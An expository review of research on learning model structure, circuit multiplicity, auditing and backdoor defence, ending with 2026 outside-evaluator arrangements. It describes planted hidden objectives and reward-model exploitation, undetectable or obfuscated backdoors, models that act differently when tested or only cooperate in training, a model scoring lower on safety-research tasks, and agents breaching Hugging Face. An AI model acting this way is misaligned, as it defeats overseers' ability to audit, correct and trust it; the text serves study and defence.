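"Artifact" fairly describes the animal preferences in small open models. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three such models. But the word is too strong for subliminal learning in general. The theorem doesn't require LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which the effect was most reliable. Blank and colleagues also found that students could still learn a steering vector when all their weights were trained, but more weakly and less consistently.

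The evidence best supports a combination of these accounts. Accidental features of the shared weights link the trait to the numbers, the student learns a shift in its activations that is often close to a single direction, and low-rank training makes that shift strong enough to change the student's output. Nief and colleagues' results are consistent with this: at ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned correction was enough to recover most of the effect.

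Amjith and colleagues found further support in a model that handles both text and images. They trained students only on numbers from teachers that had been given instructions, but 53 of the 56 students came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly more like the teacher's favourite thing. Adding one constant vector to the original model produced the same kind of shift, but a larger one.

These students often inherited the topic of a teacher's preference, but not whether the teacher loved or hated it. When asked which animal they loved, students named cats in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. But students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

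Blank and colleagues investigated why a trait doesn't pass between different models. They added each model's own steering vector for a trait and measured whether the model became better at predicting lists written by a teacher with that trait. The vectors helped most reliably when the lists came from the same model. OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's lists. The vectors helped in both directions between two versions of OLMo with different later training, so the two models may not need to be identical. The traits a student picks up therefore depend on both the data and how closely its internals already resemble the teacher's, and inspecting the data alone can miss them.

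## Learning a model's structure when its weights are open

An outsider who has a model's weights can run it on any input, read every activation and change any part to see what happens. But they may still not know how the model works, because the weights don't show which of billions of multiplications matter for a particular task. To understand the model, the outsider has to learn a shorter description, such as a circuit with an explanation of what each part computes.

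The description should also predict what happens when someone alters the model, because different mechanisms can give the same answers. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, a function known as XOR. It could compute this in at least two ways:

| | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | A or B | A and B | P and not Q |
| Second method | A and not B | B and not A | P or Q |

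The two methods give the same answer on all four possible inputs. But if A and B are both 1 and someone forces Q to 0, the first method's answer changes from 0 to 1, while the second's stays at 0.

Activations alone sometimes suggest a shorter description of a network. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, studied student networks with five times as many neurons as their teachers. They recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, and chose the few neurons that preserved the most information about these patterns. This recovered the smallest set of neurons consistent with the teacher. However, the method doesn't test what happens when someone changes the activations.

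### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network passes researchers' usual tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two inner layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two directions.

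The first search began with circuits, the parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. The researchers ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. To interpret these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted each neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

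The second search began with two candidate algorithms for XOR. For each one, the researchers looked for neurons whose activations could represent its intermediate values. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every such test, with 159 matches between them. Both can pass because they can be matched to different neurons, or to the same neurons with their activations divided up differently.

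As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the densest circuits. None of the networks had exactly one explanation of this kind. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is partly why there are so many.

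These counts make the explanations seem to disagree more than they do. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because apart from noise it has only four inputs. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

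### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Many circuits may be versions of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five open Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models' task was to copy from earlier text, so that after A B C D and later A B C, they should produce D. The researchers varied how common the copied text fragments were in the models' training data, repeated each search three times, and collected 75 circuits.

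The search found different circuits for common and rare fragments, and also when it was repeated. But connections that it found only with rare fragments generally helped with common fragments too. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. They did not look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

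Studies that count how often explanations disagree are harder to interpret if the circuits are interchangeable, because a changed claim may only reflect which circuit the search happened to pick. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures how often claims about circuits change under different reasonable choices of analysis, calls this the strongest objection to its own design.

Two circuits for the same task can also have very little in common. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". They found one circuit, then searched for another while penalizing the use of connections from the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time on its own. The first had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. They shared only 96, about twice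 as many as two random selections of those sizes would share.

This proves that GPT-2 contains two nearly separate circuits that can do the task, but it doesn't show that the intact model uses both. When the researchers removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's connections. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it.

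Different interventions on the same neurons can also suggest different explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was choosing the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons gave nearly the same output for every question, so the model relied on them for a constant signal rather than for facts about a particular city. The zeroing result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that they carried the answer.

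Yavuz then used two-step riddles. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Such swaps worked for 28 of 32 riddles across three models. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference.

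Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 riddles where the model only weakly favoured the right answer, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Part of the difference is expected, because overturning a narrow lead takes fewer neurons, which leaves more room for two separate sets among the 12.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task, but removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the intended one. Removing circuits made of individual neurons mainly hurt performance on the intended task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

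### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. On this view, two explanations can both be acceptable if they give the same predictions wherever anyone uses them. Their predictions may still differ when an outsider changes the model in a new way, as they do for the two XOR methods.

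Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that this can't settle every case, because a symmetry of the model can turn one explanation into another that is equally simple. The paper also considers the view that a network really implements one particular algorithm. Its argument is compatible with that view, but finding the true algorithm still requires evidence that rules out the others.

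Finding a circuit can show that certain parts of a model are sufficient for a task, or that changing them affects the answer, but it doesn't show that no other parts could perform the task. Two circuits that look different may also work the same way.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that draw a single picture are the hardest case for anyone who wants to judge a model's structure from its outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that take a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does.

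One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. A network drew each picture, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and connections. Over many generations, one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

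The researchers first compared the networks by drawing each neuron's activation at every pixel. In the bred network, most of these images were symmetrical, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the images were irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, changes distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles the skull's two matching sides separately, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others. They call the opposite unified and factored.

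The researchers also looked at combinations of neurons, in case the trained network was equally orderly but spread each feature across several neurons. They still found disorder. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways. This is better evidence than the images of single neurons, because it doesn't depend on where a feature is stored.

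In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) regard the evidence as limited because Picbreeder's pictures are products of human selection. They also show that the wiring matters. The bred network uses few of the possible connections between its layers. When they kept that wiring, randomized most of the weights and trained the network in the ordinary way, it developed partly symmetrical features but never became as orderly as the original.

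Do and colleagues also started with a densely connected network, then repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons and retrained it, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard methods of removing weights did not have this effect, even though they left the same number of weights. The best number of layers differed between pictures. Ordinary training can therefore find a more orderly structure, but only with suitable wiring and depth.

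People may not be essential to the breeding process either. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents chose which pictures to breed. Altering the network behind a skull they evolved changed the picture more smoothly than altering a network trained directly to produce a skull.

Training can also reward orderly structure. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's activations, and penalised the second network when its activations were hard to compress. A network trained with this penalty drew a butterfly using more regular internal patterns. With the same method, a small transformer needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic on the remainders left after dividing by 97.

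These hidden differences can affect what a network does after further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates this with the function |x|, which gives a number's size without its sign. A "unified" network can be built so that one weight controls the slope on both sides of zero. The researchers repeatedly trained networks towards a different slope and back, using only positive inputs, and then tested them on negative ones. The unified networks forgot much less than networks trained from random weights, but this advantage depended on the changes being small and compatible with the unified networks' structure.

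Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers that report advantages for unified networks, and most of the evidence comes from very small networks. Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Two separate counting mechanisms could explain this, but so could one unreliable mechanism. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the more general problem that two internal representations can be equivalent when someone only observes the model but differ when someone intervenes on it.

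### Representations have no fixed coordinates

Comparing two models' activations number by number can also make them look more different than they are. Suppose a layer outputs the activations (3, 4), and the next step multiplies them by (2, 1) and adds the products, which gives 10. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees changes every number, giving (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), but the same calculation still gives 10.

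Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, treats all such versions as one representation. Let H be a table of activations, with a row for each input in a chosen set. Its equivalence class is

[H] = {cHQ}

where Q is any rotation or reflection and c is any positive number. The next layer's weights can compensate by turning with the activations and dividing by c. In a Qwen model, Han showed that turning the activations greatly increased a number-by-number measure of difference. CKA, the similarity score used earlier to compare teachers and students, did not change.

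A high CKA score doesn't mean two models work alike, however. Han corrupted a language model and trained it to restore its original activations. CKA returned to about 0.99, but the model still predicted text very badly and almost never chose the same next fragment as the original. When Han trained it to match the original's outputs instead, it chose the same fragment 98% of the time, although its activations were no better aligned than before. How a model uses its activations depends on the weights applied to them, which CKA doesn't compare.

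The equivalence is exact only in simple networks. In transformers, several parts read the same activations, and some rescale each number separately, so only some rotations leave the function unchanged. ReLU neurons also limit the possible rotations because they can't output negative numbers such as −4, which is why the weight symmetries of ReLU networks described earlier do not include arbitrary rotations. Han also measures capability narrowly, by how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Restoring those predictions did not always restore the model's behaviour over longer stretches.

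A more demanding comparison asks whether two models implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do this without having to say what the algorithm is:

1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit for the task.
2. Check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of the other model, allowing for a linear change of coordinates.
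3. Repeat this many times. Give the pair a score near 1 if the comparison can't tell the models apart, and near 0 if it always can.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. The sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. On the task of choosing the right name, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Because the method needs a circuit to start from, its results may depend on which of several valid circuits researchers found.

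### Training a model to read activations

Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, an approach Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in *LatentQA* (2024). The interpreting model learns from examples that pair activations and a written question with a known answer. An outsider can then ask about a model in ordinary language without tracing a circuit first.

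Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained interpreters on a wider range of questions and tested them on models that held planted information. One of these models had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The interpreters could recover planted information that did not appear in the text, even though they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The best interpreters matched or beat the best competing method on three of four tests.

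Planted facts are a useful test because an interpreter can supply ordinary facts without finding them in the target model. Suppose the target model is given the text "Marie Curie was born in". An interpreter that can tell from the activations that the text is about Curie can answer "Warsaw" from its own training, whether or not the target model has learned that fact. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that methods could do well on existing tests without any access to the target's internals. The descriptions often reflected facts stored in the interpreter rather than the target.

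A fair test therefore needs facts that the interpreter doesn't already have and can't infer from the text, and a comparison with an interpreter that is given only the text. Even a correct answer shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether outsiders could find an objective that experimenters had planted in a language model. The experimenters first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One document might claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that this training had not rewarded,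 which suggested that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the experimenters had done. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are easier to interpret. The result doesn't show how much the weights helped on their own, because every team that had them also had the training data.

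In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 language models and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools to identify the behaviours. Tools that revealed useful evidence when tested alone did not always help the investigator reach the right conclusion. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent queries and read the replies.

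## Whether a model that is easier to learn is easier to judge safe

Tools for looking inside a model have not always helped investigators find hidden behaviour. That is awkward for an appealing argument, which holds that people should prefer models whose structure outsiders can learn, even over models that perform equally well. The argument has three premises:

1. To judge a model safe is to make a claim about inputs that nobody has tested.
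2. Test results show what a model does only on the tested inputs, unless something limits which models it could be.
3. Knowing the model's structure provides such a limit.

If all three hold, people have better grounds for judging a model's safety when its structure is easier to learn, and a buyer or regulator should weigh that ease separately from capability. "Safe" here means only that the model has some stated property, such as never approving a payment above a limit, on every input in a stated domain.

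Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 fragments. But some safety claims concern averages, and a random sample can support those without any knowledge of the model's internal structure. If a model failed on one input in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance that 3,000 random tests would find no failures. The same number of tests would almost certainly not reveal a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, and a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 such failures daily. The results also apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

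The one-neuron model used earlier to explain extraction shows how knowing a model's structure can help a tester draw conclusions about untested inputs. Because the outsider knew the model's form, they could work out the whole function from four answers, and so knew that its output never falls below 1. Without that knowledge, they could not have ruled out a model that gives the same four answers but outputs −1,000 at x = 2.

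### What an audit by questions can guarantee

How much a set of answers leaves open is the subject of work by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They imagine a regulator checking whether a platform's model treats two groups of people alike. The model answers yes or no, for example to loan applications, and the regulator wants to know

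μ = share of group A that gets a yes − share of group B that gets a yes

This gap ranges from −1 to 1. The auditor knows which group every possible input belongs to, and can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. After the audit, the platform may replace its model with any other that gives the same answers to the audited inputs, so repeating the queries would not expose the change. Yan and Zhang introduced this framework, called manipulation-proof auditing, in 2022.

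The platform also tells the auditor what class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. Write H for the class, h for the model the auditor queried and S for the audited inputs. The models that the auditor still can't rule out form the version space:

H(h, S) = all models h′ in H for which h′(x) = h(x) at every x in S

An audit gives a strong guarantee if every model in the version space has nearly the same gap μ. Godinot and colleagues measure this by the largest difference in μ between any two of them. They prove that if H contains every possible way of labelling the inputs, the largest difference is

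2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, 500 from each group, and the auditor checks 50 from each. The formula gives 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

For example, suppose the model answers yes to 30 of the 50 audited inputs in each group, so the measured gap is zero. The audit doesn't constrain the answers to the other 450 inputs in each group. If the platform answers yes to all of them in group A and no to all of them in group B, A gets 480 yeses and B gets 30, and the gap is 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.9. Doing the opposite gives −0.9. To bring the difference between these two extremes below 0.1, the auditor would have to check more than 950 of the 1,000 inputs.

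Choosing inputs carefully doesn't help, because in such a class the model's answer on one input gives no information about its answer on any other. Only the number of inputs audited in each group matters, so no strategy can guarantee more than randomly sampling the same number from each group. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the platform's class, because they can't rule out any labelling.

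The theorem describes the worst case. If the platform's model stayed fixed, a random sample of 50 people from each group would usually estimate the gap to within 0.2. The worst case matters when a model can treat the audited inputs differently from the rest. A platform could switch models or train its model to give the expected answers on the audit set. A model that behaved differently whenever it detected a test would create the same problem without any decision by the platform.

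Godinot and colleagues also analyse a very limited kind of model, which stores the answers to at most m inputs and outputs no for all others. Suppose m is 90 and all 100 audited answers were no. The model can output yes for at most 90 of the remaining inputs. The gap is 0.18 if those 90 are all in group A and −0.18 if they are all in group B, so the possible shift falls from 1.8 to 0.36. If m is 450 or more, the possible shift is 1.8 again.

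So knowing the kind of model helps the auditor only if models of that kind are limited in what they can do. This is a problem for anyone judging a neural network from its architecture and some test results. In the 2018 experiments on output learnability, networks fitted random labels for 25,000 photographs almost perfectly. If those photographs were the whole domain, an auditor who knew only the architecture would be in almost exactly the position the theorem describes. To narrow the possibilities much further, the auditor would need the weights or some proof about them.

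### Similar accuracy, different guarantees

It makes sense to weigh learnability separately from capability only if equally capable models can differ in what an outsider can establish about them. Experiments by Godinot and colleagues suggest that they can. Their models predicted whether students would pass an exam, whether defendants would reoffend and whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. They tried 500 settings across four families of models: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

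For each setting, they audited a random 10% of the data and estimated how far the gap between groups could still move. They also measured each setting's capacity, which is how well its models could fit random labels. The possible movement grew with capacity, and for the student and income data it came close to its maximum at the highest capacities. The effect was weaker for the defendants' data, where no setting had a capacity above 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

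The settings that predicted new cases best were mostly easy to audit, at least on the two larger data sets, so a platform that cared only about accuracy would tend to end up with an auditable model. But a platform that wanted to evade the audit could pick the setting in the same model family that was hardest to audit, and it would usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data, which has only 395 records.

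For linear models, the small loss of accuracy from evading an audit is weak evidence, because their capacity hardly varied between settings. Gradient-boosted trees give stronger evidence, because on the student data they covered almost the whole range of capacities and evasion still reduced accuracy only slightly. A customer who saw only the accuracy scores of two such models would not know that one of them left the auditor with almost no guarantee.

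This is good evidence that accuracy and auditability do not always go together in models for small tables of data. It is less direct evidence about structural learnability, because the researchers measured what a class of models could do and did not try to recover any model's weights.

### Catching a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost the same everywhere else. A program that checks invoices might approve any invoice with a certain reference number, for example. Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors because testers are unlikely to try the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether models that are easier to learn are also easier to defend against them. They define defence as a game:

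1. An attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a source of inputs and an original yes-or-no function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

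The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw labelled examples from it, but never sees the two functions side by side. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The rules help the defender because the attacker can't choose the trigger, and the defender only has to judge one input at the moment it arrives. Certifying a model before release is harder because it requires judging the whole model before any input arrives. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can use cryptography to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from the model's full description alone.

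Whether defence is possible depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. The threshold can be set to give either answer for a single input, but no threshold gives yes for the smaller of two inputs and no for the larger. The class in Godinot and colleagues' theorem contains every labelling of 1,000 inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,000.

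If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can have is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

Here Θ(d·ε) means a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of d·ε as d grows. The defender can be almost certain only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find by ordinary testing.

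This is because the defender can train students. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 examples has at most a 20% chance of including an affected input. If it doesn't include one, all the examples match the original function, so a student trained on them will usually give the original's answer on the suspicious input too. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspected function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, the figures in the proof give more than 99.8% confidence with enough votes.

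The defence works only if the student does not copy the answer that the trigger produces, whereas in most of the distillation experiments a student's failure to reproduce every answer was a shortcoming.

The learning method in the general proof takes exponential time. But if the class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that some fast algorithm can reach high agreement with any function in it, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the whole defence efficient.

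This supports a modified version of the argument for learnable models. The students in the proof learn the function's outputs, but their internals may have nothing in common with the function's, so the advantage shown by the theorem comes from learnable outputs. The theorem also applies to classes of functions, so a buyer can't use it to determine which of two trained networks from the same class is easier to defend.

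### Defence without learning, and functions that nobody can defend

The reverse implication fails because some classes of functions are easy to defend but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues' first example uses functions with random answers, in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same enormous random table. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no second function that differs from the first on only a few inputs. But no efficient learner can predict the answers. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived and leave the search for a natural one as an open problem.

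A decision tree checks one yes-or-no feature of the input at a time, follows the matching branch, and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues consider trees of moderate size whose inputs are all equally likely. Their defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts the features checked along the path, and flags the input if there are too many.

If all inputs are equally likely, only one in 2^30 reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any leaf at least that deep is therefore at most about one in a million. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must be on a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be on a long path in the original, so it is probably on one in the altered tree, which makes a long path a sign of tampering.

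This defence needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree. Learning the tree takes far more work, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for doing it from random examples alone. The tree result is the best theoretical support for the idea that structure helps, because the defender looks at how the function reached its answer. But the defender is given the tree in readable form and doesn't have to recover it.

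Having the full description of a general Boolean circuit, which is a program made of "and", "or" and "not" gates, may not help a defender at all. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on such circuits. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits, which means rewriting them so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits a rewritten version came from.

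Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn its structure or find what is hidden in it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic example, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The difficulty of reverse engineering real networks is consistent with the second possibility.

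Much simpler structures can mislead an inspector too. Christiano and colleagues describe a pair of logical formulas, found by Thomas Read, that disagree on exactly one input. An inspector might search the altered formula for gates that very rarely receive some combination of inputs. The search would find none, because every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight when the formula's inputs are random. But if the inspector first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, the new version has a part that is almost never active. Two versions of a function with identical outputs can therefore differ in how easy they are to check, and neither an accuracy test nor an agreement score could show this difference.

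Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they resemble a possible failure of advanced AI, in which a system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, while the circumstances in which an AI system misbehaves would depend on its architecture and training data. They are also wary of relying on students in this case, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system. The experiments on subliminal learning give another reason for caution, since students picked up traits from data that looked harmless.

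Investigators of a real AI system could have access to its whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues note that in their cryptographic example, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger. Investigators may therefore be able to learn things from a model's training history that are hard to find from its finished weights alone.

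### Objections to rewarding learnability

A model can be easy to learn and harmful. With a handful of queries, an outsider could recover a rule that rejects every loan applicant over 60, but the rule would still be discriminatory. Learnability helps an auditor judge correctly whether a model is safe, so it can count towards confidence in that judgement but not towards the model's safety. A regulator who counted it towards safety would prefer the loan rule to a complicated model that treats people fairly.

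Partial recovery is a more serious problem because it may leave out the part that matters for safety. The complete label-only attack described earlier missed only neurons that were almost always off. A neuron that responds to a backdoor's trigger would be off for nearly all inputs, so it is the kind of neuron such an attack would miss. A good average match can hide the same kind of omission, as it did in one run of Expand-and-Cluster.

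Recovering 99% of a model's neurons does not guarantee that the model is safe, because the missing 1% could contain a backdoor. The limit that the recovered structure was supposed to place on the model's behavior would then not hold. It would be more useful to state the inputs on which the recovered structure provably accounts for the model's answers. Someone with the model's weights isn't missing any neurons, but still has to interpret the weights.

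There are also ways to establish a property without learning the model. Random sampling can estimate an average failure rate, and counting questions can expose a backdoor in a decision tree. A separate program that blocks payments above a limit enforces that limit no matter what the model does. Godinot and colleagues suggest that platforms could supply certificates, which are proofs that may be hard to produce but are easy to check. Structural learnability therefore isn't necessary for every safety judgement. It may still help with properties that nobody knows how to sample, enforce or certify, although the auditing experiments described earlier gave mixed evidence on how much internal access helps.

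How easily someone can learn a model's structure depends on their access to it. If anyone can recover the structure through ordinary queries, a developer may rightly object that whatever helps an auditor also helps a competitor or a thief. But a model could be hard to extract from outside and still be easy to study for someone with the weights, and a regulator could ask only that it be easy to study with the weights. Some conflict would remain, because an assessor who understands a model could leak what they know, and publishing the evidence for a safety judgement may reveal how the model was built. AI companies and their assessors had to negotiate over this in late 2026.

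### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

In July 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, and its rival Anthropic made a similar commitment.

Anthropic was the first to begin, and on 15 October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their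 findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. By default, METR can therefore learn a great deal about Anthropic's models, training and safeguards, but not the architecture, which is a basic fact about the models' structure. Tracing a circuit would be hard without knowing the architecture, although that knowledge would not by itself narrow down a large network's possible behaviour much.

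METR's first report from this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it is not about model internals either. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

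OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table sorts these arrangements, and a finding OpenAI reported that month, by what they examine.

| Arrangement or finding | What it examines | Behaviour or structure |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | mainly behaviour |
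| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | mainly behaviour |
| METR at OpenAI | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | the internals of models, including during training | structure |
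| OpenAI's finding about its GPT-6 Astra model | lower scores on tasks framed as safety research | behaviour |

Only Goodfire's work is directly about internal structure, and its public role is the least clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of this assessment the vaguest of the four. Learning more about a model's internals might make it safer without giving outsiders much more evidence to judge it by.

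The other assessors have internal access but will use it mostly to study behaviour. METR can sample from saved versions of the model and read records of what it did in training. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months checking four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developer did not intend). The review could show where those tests leave too many possibilities open, though it won't uncover any of the model's internal mechanisms.

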